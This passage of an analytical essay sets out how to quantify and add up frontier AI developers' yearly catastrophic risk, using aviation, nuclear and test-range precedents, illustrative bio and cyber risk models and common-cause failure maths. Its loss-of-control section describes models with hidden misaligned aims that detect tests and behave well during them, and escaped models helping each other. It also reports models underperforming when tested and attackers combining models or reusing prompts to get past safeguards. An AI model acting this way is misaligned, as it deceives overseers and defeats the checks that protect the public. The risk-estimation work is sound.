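As of August 2026, the limit still applied to each launch separately, according to *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of US federal regulations. Twice as many launches can therefore mean twice the risk to the public. The FAA said in 2016 that it would review the limit periodically, considering the number of launches among other things. American military test ranges have a more direct safeguard. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) limits expected casualties to 100 per million missions and, for ranges that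 measure annual risk, to 0.003 per year. Thirty missions at the full per-mission limit would reach the yearly limit.

### Four possible units for AI

A risk tolerance for AI could apply to each model, each release, each set amount of use, or each firm-year, meaning everything one company does with its models in a year. The table shows what a 0.1% tolerance would permit under each option. It assumes that all the risks are independent and that each of the eight developers has five models in service, makes three releases a year and provides ten billion hours of use.

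| Illustrative case: the 0.1% applies to | Aggregate risk in one year | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| each model in service, each year | 3.9% | models still in development; attacks that combine several models |
| each release | 2.4% | old models still in service; small updates |
| each billion hours of use | 7.7% | accidents during development; copies that nobody can monitor |
| each firm-year | 0.8% | harm that comes later, unless the rules include it |

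A limit per model has the same weakness as a limit per reactor, because a developer gets a new allowance with every model it adds. It is also hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, since developers keep training and adapting existing models. Kasirzadeh warns that several models could together exceed a catastrophic threshold that each stays below, for example when attackers use one model for the steps that another refuses or can't do.

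Limits per release fit the way companies make decisions, but a company can get around them by splitting a release. Suppose a developer has a limit of 0.1% per release and a model with a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe. It could first offer the model as a chatbot, then give it access to software tools, and finally let customers retrain it. If each step adds 0.1%, all three pass, and the public still faces the full 0.3% risk. The developer may not be trying to evade the limit, because releasing a model in stages is often sensible.

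The count also depends on what qualifies as a release. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a company that uses a model only internally hasn't deployed it. Large developers must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also publish a report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but each developer's own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial. The law is stricter about computing power. It adds the computation for later modifications to that for the original training, so a developer can't stay below the law's size threshold by dividing the training into stages.

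A limit per hour of use would resemble aviation's limits per flight-hour. Analysts could compare a popular service with a small one, and could detect a rising rate of misuse even if the number of users changed. But if use grew tenfold, so would the permitted risk. Hours are also a poor measure of danger, because a million people can ask for recipes without adding any risk, while one skilled attacker needs only a few hours to do serious harm. And once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer no longer knows how much they use it.

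### The case for the firm-year

The firm-year is the best basis for an industry total. It covers training, internal use, new releases, updates and old models still in service, so a developer gains nothing by relabelling one as another. Analysts can also add up the figures for different companies without knowing how many models each one runs. Some of the necessary reporting already exists, since Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its deployed models and SB 53's summaries of internal use cover a company rather than a single release.

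Developers could still try to divide their risk in other ways. A company could create a subsidiary with its own allowance, or make one release in December and the next in January. To prevent this, a regulator should treat affiliated companies as one developer, as is done under SB 53 when determining which companies are large enough for its stricter duties. The regulator should also apply the limit to any twelve-month period instead of the calendar year.

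Annual risk estimates should include harm that this year's activities cause after the year ends. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would suit the business cycle but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. If only a quarter of the risk from this year's activities falls within 12 months, the eight developers' estimates in the example would add up to about 0.2% instead of 0.8%. Developers should therefore estimate the chance that what they do this year ever causes a catastrophe, or does so within a long fixed period such as ten years.

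This matters most for open-weight models. If people could misuse a downloaded model for ten years, with a 0.02% chance of catastrophe each year, the developer should record about 0.2% in the year of release. That is twice the tolerance in the example, although each year's risk is only a fifth of it. If the developer can withdraw a model, it need only record, each year, the risk from that year's service, including any harm that appears later. The total for one year's activities is therefore not quite the same as the chance of a catastrophe during that year, which also includes the risk left over from earlier releases.

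Even with a yearly limit, a developer still needs to check each release beforehand, while it can still change its mind. It should estimate how much risk the release would add to its total for the year, and go ahead only if the total stays within the limit. Checking every small update would be impractical. The Range Commanders Council lets test ranges manage risk by the year alone if their operations are frequent and each poses only about a hundredth of the risk allowed per mission. AI developers could treat minor updates the same way, as long as they include the risk from every update in the yearly total.

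## Turning capability thresholds into probabilities

The firm-year is the unit a probability should apply to, but safety frameworks don't give probabilities. The labels "High" and "Critical" and Anthropic's numbered safety standards each link a capability to a set of safeguards. Two models with the same label can carry very different risks, and eight labels can't be added together to get a total risk.

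### One risk, three definitions

Biological weapons allow the closest comparison, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that could help fairly unskilled attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' wording, which the table condenses. The last row follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

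| Threshold | Who gets help | What the help achieves | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (April 2026 wording) | people with basic technical backgrounds | making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | none in the definition |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | novices | creating known biological or chemical threats | tools available in 2021 |
| Google, uplift level 1 (April 2026) | actors with low to medium resources | extra expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | a world without generative AI |

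A model could cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others. If it helped novices grow a known pathogen that they had no means of spreading, it would meet OpenAI's definition but probably not Anthropic's, which includes deployment. Google's definition is the closest to a statement of risk because it refers to expected harm, but Google doesn't say how much harm counts as severe.

None of the three gives the number of people helped or their chance of success. The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Out of 10,000 novices who wanted a weapon, that would be either one person or all 10,000.

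The strength of the evidence behind the companies' labels also varies. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's lower threshold, and wrote a year later that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes that threshold. OpenAI first announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra's hacking ability, and later concluded that the model had reached it.

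Some thresholds are numerical, but the numbers are not probabilities of harm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposes a limit of 41.3% on tests of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, based on the performance of human experts. That percentage is a test score, and it doesn't correspond to any particular probability that a model will cause an epidemic.

Counting labels can even rank models in the wrong order. Anterola and colleagues describe two models released in April 2026 that testers ran through the same 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI rated it High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten but crossed no threshold, because Anthropic's policy has none for cyberattacks.

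### From a label to a yearly chance

To get a probability, an analyst has to describe a specific route to harm and estimate each step. Anterola and colleagues use the same basic structure as the Canvey Island team did for gas leaks: the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. For a yearly chance of catastrophe, the calculation can run as follows:

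1. Describe the scenario. Here, a small group uses one developer's models to prepare an attack with a known pathogen, and a catastrophe means more than 1,000 deaths.
2. Estimate how many groups are willing and able to try (A).
3. Estimate how many attempts each makes per year (r).
4. Estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds without frontier AI (p).
5. Estimate how many times higher that chance becomes with the model's full help (m).
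6. Estimate the chance that the developer's safeguards fail to stop the group from getting that help (s).
7. Estimate the chance that a successful attack is severe enough to count (v).

The extra catastrophes to expect each year because of the model are then

A × r × p × (m − 1) × s × v.

A small result is almost equal to the chance of at least one catastrophe. The table uses invented numbers, chosen so that the central estimate equals the 0.1% that each developer tolerates in the illustrative case. The last column shows the result as one input varies across its range and the others stay at their central values.

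| Illustrative input | Central value | Range | Added yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups (A) | 20 | 5 to 80 | 0.025% to 0.4% |
| Attempts per group per year (r) | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.05% to 0.2% |
| Success without AI (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.01% to 1% |
| Multiplier from AI (m) | 6 | 3.5 to 11 | 0.05% to 0.2% |
| Safeguards fail (s) | 20% | 5% to 80% | 0.025% to 0.4% |
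| Severe enough to count (v) | 50% | 25% to 100% | 0.05% to 0.2% |

With the central values, the yearly chance of such an attack is 0.1% without AI, and the model adds another 0.1 percentage points. The chance of success without AI accounts for about half of the total uncertainty, because the inputs are multiplied together and this one has the widest range, measured as a ratio. The number of groups and the safeguards account for a little under a fifth each.

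Setting every input to its lowest value gives about 1 in 1.3 million, and setting every input to its highest gives more than 50%. Neither result is informative, because six independent errors would rarely all be in the same direction. Analysts therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which they draw a random value for each input from its range, multiply the values, and repeat many times. If each range covers 90% of the plausible values and those values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results lie between roughly 0.004% and 2.5%. The median is still about 0.1%, but the mean is about 0.6%, because a few very high results pull it up. From the same evidence, a developer would meet the 0.1% tolerance if it reported the median but exceed it sixfold if it reported the mean. The mean is the right figure for a total across developers, because adding the developers' means gives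 the mean of the total, which isn't generally true of medians.

The formula leaves out attackers who would never have tried without AI. If the model also doubled the number of attempts, the added risk would be 0.3% instead of 0.1%. To include these attackers, Anterola and colleagues calculate the full risk with AI and subtract the full risk without it.

### How much evidence there is for each input

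Anterola and colleagues chose not to calculate a total for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks have been too rare for analysts to check estimates of attempts, success or casualties against a record. For cybercrime, analysts can use breach reports and police statistics to correct their estimates. The dominant input in the invented example is therefore also one of the hardest to measure in reality.

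The multiplier has been studied more. In Anthropic's trials, protocols written with the help of Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the twofold increase that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, and a model may underperform if it detects that it is being tested. The increase in protocol scores also doesn't measure the increase in someone's chance of killing people.

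That gap matters because an attack succeeds only if every stage does. Suppose the 1 in 1,000 comes from a 50% chance of planning the attack properly, 10% of acquiring the materials, 10% of producing the weapon and 20% of delivering it. An AI model that made the planning perfect would only double the overall chance. Anterola and colleagues find that models already help a great deal with information, while the measured help across the whole chain is low and uncertain. They warn against taking too much comfort from this. An attacker blocked on one route may have another, and with two independent routes that each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Laboratory automation and AI design tools are also weakening the physical barriers.

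Companies have evidence that outsiders lack about the number of attempts. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped, among other things, research that could have led to biological weapons. Blocked requests show that some people were interested, but not how many of them had the skill and equipment to go on.

The probability that safeguards fail depends on oversights as well as deliberate attacks. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Contractors are much less worrying than the general public, so the added risk may have been small. But an estimate based only on how often testers trick the filters would have missed this failure.

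Four of the six inputs (the groups, their attempts, their success without AI, and the severity) do not depend on the developer. An outside body could estimate these once for all developers, and each company would supply only the multiplier and the failure rate of its safeguards. The absolute figures would still be uncertain, but differences between companies would reflect their models and safeguards rather than different assumptions about terrorists.

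### SaferAI's nine cyber models

SaferAI, which scored the companies' frameworks, has done this kind of calculation for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) describes nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model combines the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The team first used threat intelligence and case studies to estimate these values for attacks made without AI, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline.

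They then linked the inputs to two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which consist of hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. Experts assumed that an AI system could solve a given task and everything easier, then estimated how much it would help an attacker at each step. American nuclear regulators also use this method, called expert elicitation, where records are scarce, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). SaferAI used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 specialists it invited took part, and they covered one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other scenarios, the team had language models play the part of experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

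The AI of late 2025 raised expected yearly losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The estimates fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to how those experts narrowed the ranges they were given. An AI system able to solve every benchmark task would raise the risk significantly further. No single input drove the increase across all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor.

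Those "current" figures are based on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks. Now that Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical level, the estimates for a system that solves every task probably fit the present situation better.

The results depended heavily on the choice of expert. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the total increase were in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. One human gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and several gave narrow ranges even though their estimates were far from the group's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers because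 specialists can use them, unlike a label, to find the particular input on which they disagree.

SaferAI's figures also can't go straight into a total for catastrophes, because they measure expected yearly losses in dollars. Anterola and colleagues' cyber estimate has the same problem. They calculated that public access to a highly capable model could add about $68 billion a year to a baseline of about $500 billion in worldwide cybercrime, though they stress that many of their inputs are illustrative guesses. About 73% of the increase comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, and most of those incidents fall far below California's $1 billion threshold for a single event. The expected loss can therefore be very large even if no single incident is a catastrophe. To get a figure for the industry total, an analyst would need to estimate how often one incident exceeds the threshold.

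### Working backwards from a tolerance

Developers can also run the same model in reverse, starting with an acceptable risk and working out the safeguards it requires. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers first set a tolerance, such as no more than a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, and then use a risk model to turn that tolerance into pairs of measurable limits. Each pair covers a key risk indicator, which is a proxy for danger such as the score on a set of hacking tasks, and a key control indicator, which is a proxy for protection such as how often containment works. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator determines the third.

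In the biological example, with the other inputs at their central values and a tolerance of 0.1%, a model that makes success 6 times as likely needs safeguards that fail no more than 20% of the time. The limit drops to 10% for a model that makes success 11 times as likely, and to 2% at 51 times. A developer that can't meet the limit must pause development until it can. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so in practice companies can mainly adjust how capable their models are.

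This improves on a bare capability threshold because a reader can trace each safeguard to a level of risk. But the limits are as uncertain as the risk model used to derive them. If attackers without AI succeed 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the permitted failure rate for the first model falls from 20% to 2%. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the risk society will accept from AI systems overall, so a single developer that used all of it would leave nothing for the others.

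### What developers published in 2026

The developers' 2026 documents mostly express likelihood in words. Google will release a model that has reached one of its thresholds once the increase in the likelihood of harm is at "an acceptable level", which it does not quantify. In judging this, it may consider whether other companies' models have similar abilities and weaker protections. A model at one of Google's critical levels also needs a safety case. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

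Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case on misaligned models (models with aims their developer didn't intend) into numbered claims, which makes it much easier to examine than a single verdict. But it grades the claims in words such as "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely". A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% will estimate ten times the risk of one who takes it to mean 0.5%. OpenAI concedes in its September guidelines on safety cases that AI is hard to analyse as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

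### Why not trust the numbers, or do without them?

Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them, and they warn that limits on risk may reward companies for low estimates. A developer could produce a low estimate without committing fraud. If it lowers each of the six factors in the formula by 30%, every factor still looks reasonable, but the result falls from 0.1% to about 0.012%.

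Collman, Rogero and Brewer object from the opposite side, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, that companies give no numbers at all. They wrote it for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, though they speak only for themselves. They reviewed five frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and found none that stated how much risk would remain after safeguards or planned to estimate it. In their view, the companies guard against the dangers they have thought of and treat everything else as negligible. They add that tests show only the minimum a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. A proper assessment would include the chance of missing a dangerous ability, even if that number is a guess.

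Collman and colleagues predict that honest figures would show the risk to be unacceptable, and say that companies avoid producing them for this reason, but they don't demonstrate either point. Their demand for published numbers is compatible with Koessler's caution, because a company can publish an estimate without basing its decision on that estimate alone. The better argument against publication is that a figure like "0.1%" looks far more certain than it is. Three practices would reduce that danger and also weaken the incentive to estimate low.

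A regulator could compare the tolerance with the mean or the 95th percentile of the developer's risk estimate instead of a best guess. In the biological example, the 95th percentile is about 2.5%, so the developer would have to improve its evidence or its safeguards before it could claim to meet the 0.1% tolerance. The developer could still cheat by making its ranges too narrow, and SaferAI's study suggests that experts may do this even without an incentive.

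Experts chosen by a regulator have less reason to please the company than experts it chooses itself. But they need access to the company's test results and misuse records, and few people understand both biological weapons and AI. The choice of method also needs outside control, because SaferAI's evidence suggests that a developer free to use simulated experts could get a much lower figure than a human panel would give.

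**Safety margins.** A developer could aim for a tenth of its risk tolerance, to allow for scenarios nobody listed. Google already does something similar with capabilities, setting alert thresholds that a model should trip before it reaches a critical level. Choosing the size of the margin takes judgement, and a large one will delay some releases that would have been harmless. A margin's usefulness also depends on how accurate the risk estimate is, so regulators need to test the estimates against incidents as well.

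### Loss of control

These methods work least well for the risk that AI systems escape human control. Biological attacks are rare, but known groups have attempted them, and experts can assess the physical obstacles. For AI systems causing a catastrophe on their own, there is no past frequency to use and no population of independent attackers to count. If one copy of a model has a hidden aim, every copy probably has it, so a year without trouble is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for separate terrorist groups. The model may also detect the tests and behave well during them.

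An analyst can still break the problem into conditional steps, as Anthropic does in its August report. It judges its models unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If a model had both, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "somewhat likely" to be prevented. If, for illustration, these phrases mean a 10% to 30% chance of covert abilities, a 1% to 5% chance of misalignment, and a 30% to 50% chance that prevention fails, multiplying them gives a risk between 0.03% and 0.75%. That range includes the 0.1% tolerance, but it may be too low because the three steps are connected. A model with strong covert abilities is the one most likely to hide its misalignment from testers and get past the safeguards. Anthropic lists several ways its assessment could be wrong, including stronger covert abilities than expected, sudden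 changes as models grow, and models recognizing tests without anyone noticing.

Other approaches give useful warnings without producing a probability. Google monitors models for stealth and for awareness of their own situation, and reassesses the risk periodically once it can't rule out that a model would seriously undermine human control. For AI that automates AI research, which could make loss of control more likely, Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on whether progress has departed from its earlier trend.

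Developers should therefore report loss of control separately, as a range with the reasoning behind each step. Campos and colleagues allow for this with a second form of tolerance, a maximum probability for a scenario described in words. If a regulator merged loss of control and biological risk into one figure, a small change in the meaning of "very unlikely" could outweigh all of a developer's improvements to its biological safeguards.

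## Adding the developers' risks together

The simplest way to combine the developers' estimates is to add them, which gives 0.8% a year in the illustrative case. The sum has a clear meaning even if the risks are connected in ways nobody understands, but it is not quite the aggregate risk.

### What the sum means

Imagine 100,000 possible versions of next year, and say that a developer "fails" in a version if its activities cause a catastrophe. Each of the eight developers fails in 100 versions, so there are 800 failures in total, or an average of 0.008 per version. The sum of the developers' risks is therefore the expected number of failures next year. Connections between the developers can't change this number, because moving a failure from one version to another leaves the total at 800.

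Aggregate risk is the share of years with at least one failure, and this does depend on how the failures bunch together. A year with a catastrophe contains at least one failure, so 800 failures can't occupy more than 800 years. Aggregate risk is therefore at most 0.8%, which it reaches if no two developers ever fail in the same year. It is at least 0.1%, because the 100 years in which any one developer fails all count. It falls that low only if all eight always fail together. For any set of developers with risks p₁ to pₙ,

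largest single p ≤ aggregate risk ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

If the risks are independent, at least one failure occurs in about 797 of the 100,000 years, which is almost at the top of the range.

The bounds are closer together when one developer accounts for most of the risk. If one developer had a risk of 0.5% and the other seven had 0.05% each, the aggregate risk would be between 0.5% and 0.85%.

### Why failures might coincide

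Developers train their models in similar ways, and the models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models to about 14,000. It counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers. In the larger group, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. In the smaller group, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

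*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The correlation was just as high without the questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data.

Neither result gives the chance that a second developer fails if the first one does. Models can make the same mistake because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a shared exam mistake is very different from a shared catastrophe. Still, the studies make it hard to justify treating developers' loss-of-control risks as independent by default, since a flaw in a common training method could affect several companies' models at once.

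Shared suppliers could also link the developers' risks. If several developers rented computers from one cloud company, a single break-in could expose all their models to theft. Their safeguards can have a common weakness too. Researchers have used open models to develop prompts that then got past the safeguards of closed ones.

Unlike overlap between developers, overlap between one developer's safeguards raises that developer's own risk, so its estimate has to include this effect before anyone adds the estimates up. Suppose a developer has two layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time. An attack gets through both layers 1% of the time if they fail independently, but 10% of the time if they share the same weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines which techniques for making AI systems behave as intended share ways of failing, and recommends research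 on techniques that fail differently from the leading ones. Its analysis is exploratory and covers only a sample of techniques.

The same doubt applies when a developer uses one AI model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

Finally, the developers face many of the same attackers. In the earlier biological example, 20 groups and safeguards that fail 20% of the time gave one developer a risk of 0.1%. The total for eight such developers depends on who the groups are and what they do:

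| Illustrative case: eight developers, each with a 0.1% risk from biological attacks | Total |
|---|---|
| Each developer faces 20 different groups | 0.8% |
| The same 20 groups try all eight developers, whose safeguards fail independently | 0.42% |
| The same 20 groups try all eight, whose safeguards all share one weakness | 0.1% |

In the middle row, the probability that a group gets help from at least one of the eight developers is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. That is about four times the 20% for a single developer, so adding the other seven raises the total risk from 0.1% to about 0.4%, rather than eightfold.

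This calculation assumes that attackers know about every model and can easily switch. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues question both assumptions in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025). An attacker may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, and may find some models hard to run. A group that tries only the best-known model gains nothing from a weakness in another model.

### The beta-factor model

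Nuclear engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together because they share a weakness or the same event hits them. The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failure probability p into two parts. A share β comes from causes that disable every component at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect that component alone. For n developers,

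aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − βp) × (1 − (1 − β)p)ⁿ ≈ p × (n − (n − 1)β).

Suppose β is 10% for the eight developers. Each then has a 0.09% risk of its own, and all eight share a 0.01% risk of failing together from a common cause. The eight separate risks add up to about 0.72%, and the common cause brings the total to about 0.73%.

| Illustrative case: share of risk from common causes (β) | At least one developer fails | Two or more fail | All eight fail |
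|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80% | 1 in 36,000 | practically never |
| 10% | 0.73% | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 0.45% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 0.10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The expected number of failures is 0.008 a year in every row. As β rises, fewer years have a catastrophe, but more developers fail in each of those years. If each failure killed 1,000 people, the expected death toll would be eight a year in every row, but the chance of losing 8,000 people in one year would rise from almost zero in the top row to 1 in 1,000 in the bottom row. Someone who cares only about avoiding any catastrophe should prefer the bottom row, and someone worried about a disaster too large to recover from should prefer the top one.

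The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study of a site with two reactors shows both effects with real estimates. Cooper and Kuritzky give each reactor a yearly chance of core damage of about 1 in 8,000. If the two were independent, both would suffer damage about once in 64 million years. Allowing for their connections raises the estimate to once in 77,000 years, over 800 times as often. The connections hardly affect the chance of damage to at least one core, which is about 1 in 4,200 a year, compared with 1 in 4,000 from adding the two risks.

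These results also show that whether a value of β is cautious depends on what is being estimated. The team's deliberately high coupling factors were cautious for estimating the chance of accidents at both reactors. But a high β lowers the estimated chance of at least one catastrophe among AI developers, so the cautious choice there is zero.

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate β, so any value is a judgement. β should also differ between risks. It should be higher for loss of control through a flaw in a widespread training method than for an employee's mistake at one company.

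The model is also crude in that each cause affects either one developer or all of them. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nuclear risk assessments now mostly use the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, which have separate parameters for failures of two components, three components and so on. An analyst of AI risk can often get the same benefit by listing the groups of developers that share something. If four of the eight developers used the same security supplier, and half of each one's risk came from that supplier's failure, adding up the developers' risks would count the same 0.05% risk four times. Counting it once would give a total of about 0.65%.

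Shared practices can also reduce risk. Cooper and Kuritzky report a general belief that common training and procedures at the two reactors do more good than harm. Similarly, AI developers that warn each other about a new attack may each lower their own risk, even as their safeguards become more alike.

### When the sum is too high

The sum overstates aggregate risk whenever failures overlap, and it can exceed 100% when the individual risks are large. An online forum commenter imagined three developers that each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, but only a 10% chance of making it safe enough not to. In this scenario, the first such system settles the outcome, because a safe one would prevent dangerous ones from arising later.

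With one developer, the chance of doom is 80% × 90%, or 72%. With two, the chance that at least one succeeds in building such a system is 1 − 0.2², or 96%, so the chance of doom is 86.4%. With three, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2%, and the chance of doom is 89.28%. The third developer adds less than three percentage points because at least one of the first two would very probably have succeeded anyway. Adding three risks of 72% would give 216%, but a probability can't exceed 100%.

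The effect almost disappears when the risks are small. If each developer had a 0.1% chance of building such a system instead of 80%, the third developer would raise the chance of doom from 0.18% to 0.27%, which is nearly its full share. So the example matters for people who think catastrophe is likely, but hardly at all if the total risk is around 0.8%.

It also doesn't show that the third developer is harmless. By the same calculation, each of the three developers adds only 2.88 points, for a sum of 8.64, while the total risk is 89 points.

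### When the sum is too low

The sum is an upper limit only if every possible catastrophe appears in at least one developer's estimate and each estimate accounts for the other seven developers also operating. A company that tests its own model in isolation will miss some of the risk.

Attackers can combine models, for instance. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied attackers who split a harmful task into parts, giving the difficult but innocent parts to a frontier model and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that was less likely to refuse. One experiment tested whether they could produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. The best-known pair in the study, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded about 3%. Splitting the task but giving every part to the same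 model worked hardly any better than not splitting it, so the gain came from combining the models.

The gain varied a great deal. One of the weaker models succeeded 25% of the time on its own and only 31% with its best partner. Jones and colleagues also used one AI model to write the tasks and another to grade the results, and the models they tested are now old. But success generally rose as either model improved, so the existence of newer models is not a reason to ignore the problem.

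If neither company's tests reveal an attack that needs both companies' models, both will leave it out of their risk estimates. Eight developers form 28 pairs. If each pair created an extra 0.01% risk that neither developer had counted, the total would rise from 0.8% to as much as 1.08%. A ninth developer would add eight new pairs as well as its own risk. The weaker model in a pair may also come from a company that isn't included in the total. Because a new release can make an old model more dangerous, Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing for combinations for as long as a model is in service.

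AI systems could also make each other more dangerous without an attacker. Williams and colleagues suggest that several models that had escaped human control might amplify each other's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies, but they don't estimate how likely this is. As with knock-on accidents between chemical plants, the effect on the total depends on what the first event would have done alone. If one escaped model causes a catastrophe and then helps another cause a second in the same year, the number of catastrophes rises but the number of years with at least one doesn't. If people could have contained either model alone but can't contain both, the interaction causes a catastrophe that neither model's separate risk estimate included.

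The total can also be too low because use grows. Williams and colleagues point out that accidents, such as harm from bad health advice, become more likely as more people use poorly protected models. A second popular model therefore adds accident risk even if it is no worse than the first. The developers' sum includes this added risk only if each company estimates the coming year's use instead of relying on last year's. In the illustrative case, if all the risk were proportional to use and use doubled unexpectedly, the true sum would be 1.6%.

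All these calculations hold the developers' behaviour fixed. If one company's release leads another to weaken its safeguards, the individual estimates change as well.

### Uncertainty that the estimates share

Two estimates can be wrong for the same reason even if the events they describe are unconnected. For example, all eight developers might rely on the same guess about how often terrorists succeed without AI. If that guess is too low, all eight estimates are too low. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, calls this state-of-knowledge correlation.

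Suppose each developer's true risk is equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.18%, which gives a mean of 0.1%, and that failures are independent given those true risks. If one unknown fact determines the risk for all eight developers, the aggregate risk is equally likely to be about 0.16% or about 1.4%. If a separate unknown fact determines each developer's risk, overestimates for some developers will tend to offset underestimates for others, and there is a 93% chance that the eight true risks add up to between 0.48% and 1.12%.

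The overall chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.8% in both cases. Shared uncertainty mainly widens the range around the total, whereas a common cause lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe and raises the chance of several. Shared uncertainty also makes multiple failures more likely, because one developer's failure would be evidence that the risk was higher for everybody. It raises the chance that two or more developers fail from 1 in 36,000 to about 1 in 22,000, which is a much smaller increase than a β of 10% produces.

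Analysts need to distinguish the two because they have different remedies. Better research on terrorists' abilities would narrow the range but would not reduce the developers' exposure to a common supplier. Replacing the supplier at some of the companies would make it less likely that all of them fail together, without adding to what is known about terrorists.

### Reporting the total

A single figure can't convey all this. The following procedure produces a range that other people can check:

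1. Collect a mean estimate from every developer for the same harm and period. Have an outside body estimate the risk for those that provide none.
2. Add the estimates, and report the result as the expected number of failures. Report the largest single estimate as the lower bound on their combined risk.
3. List what the developers share, including attackers, suppliers, training methods and safeguards. Choose a low, central and high β for each type of risk, and give the reasons.
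4. Add separate entries for catastrophes that no single developer's estimate includes, such as attacks that combine models. Count an event that involves several developers once.
5. Calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe and the chance that several developers fail together.
6. Vary the assumptions that all the estimates share, moving every developer's figure in the same direction at once.
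7. Rank the contributors by how much each result would fall without them.

For the eight developers, steps 3 to 5 might produce this:

| Illustrative total for one year | Central | Range | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures at one developer alone | 0.72% | 0.40% to 0.80% | β is 10%, or between 50% and 0% |
| Failures at all eight together | 0.01% | 0% to 0.05% | the same |
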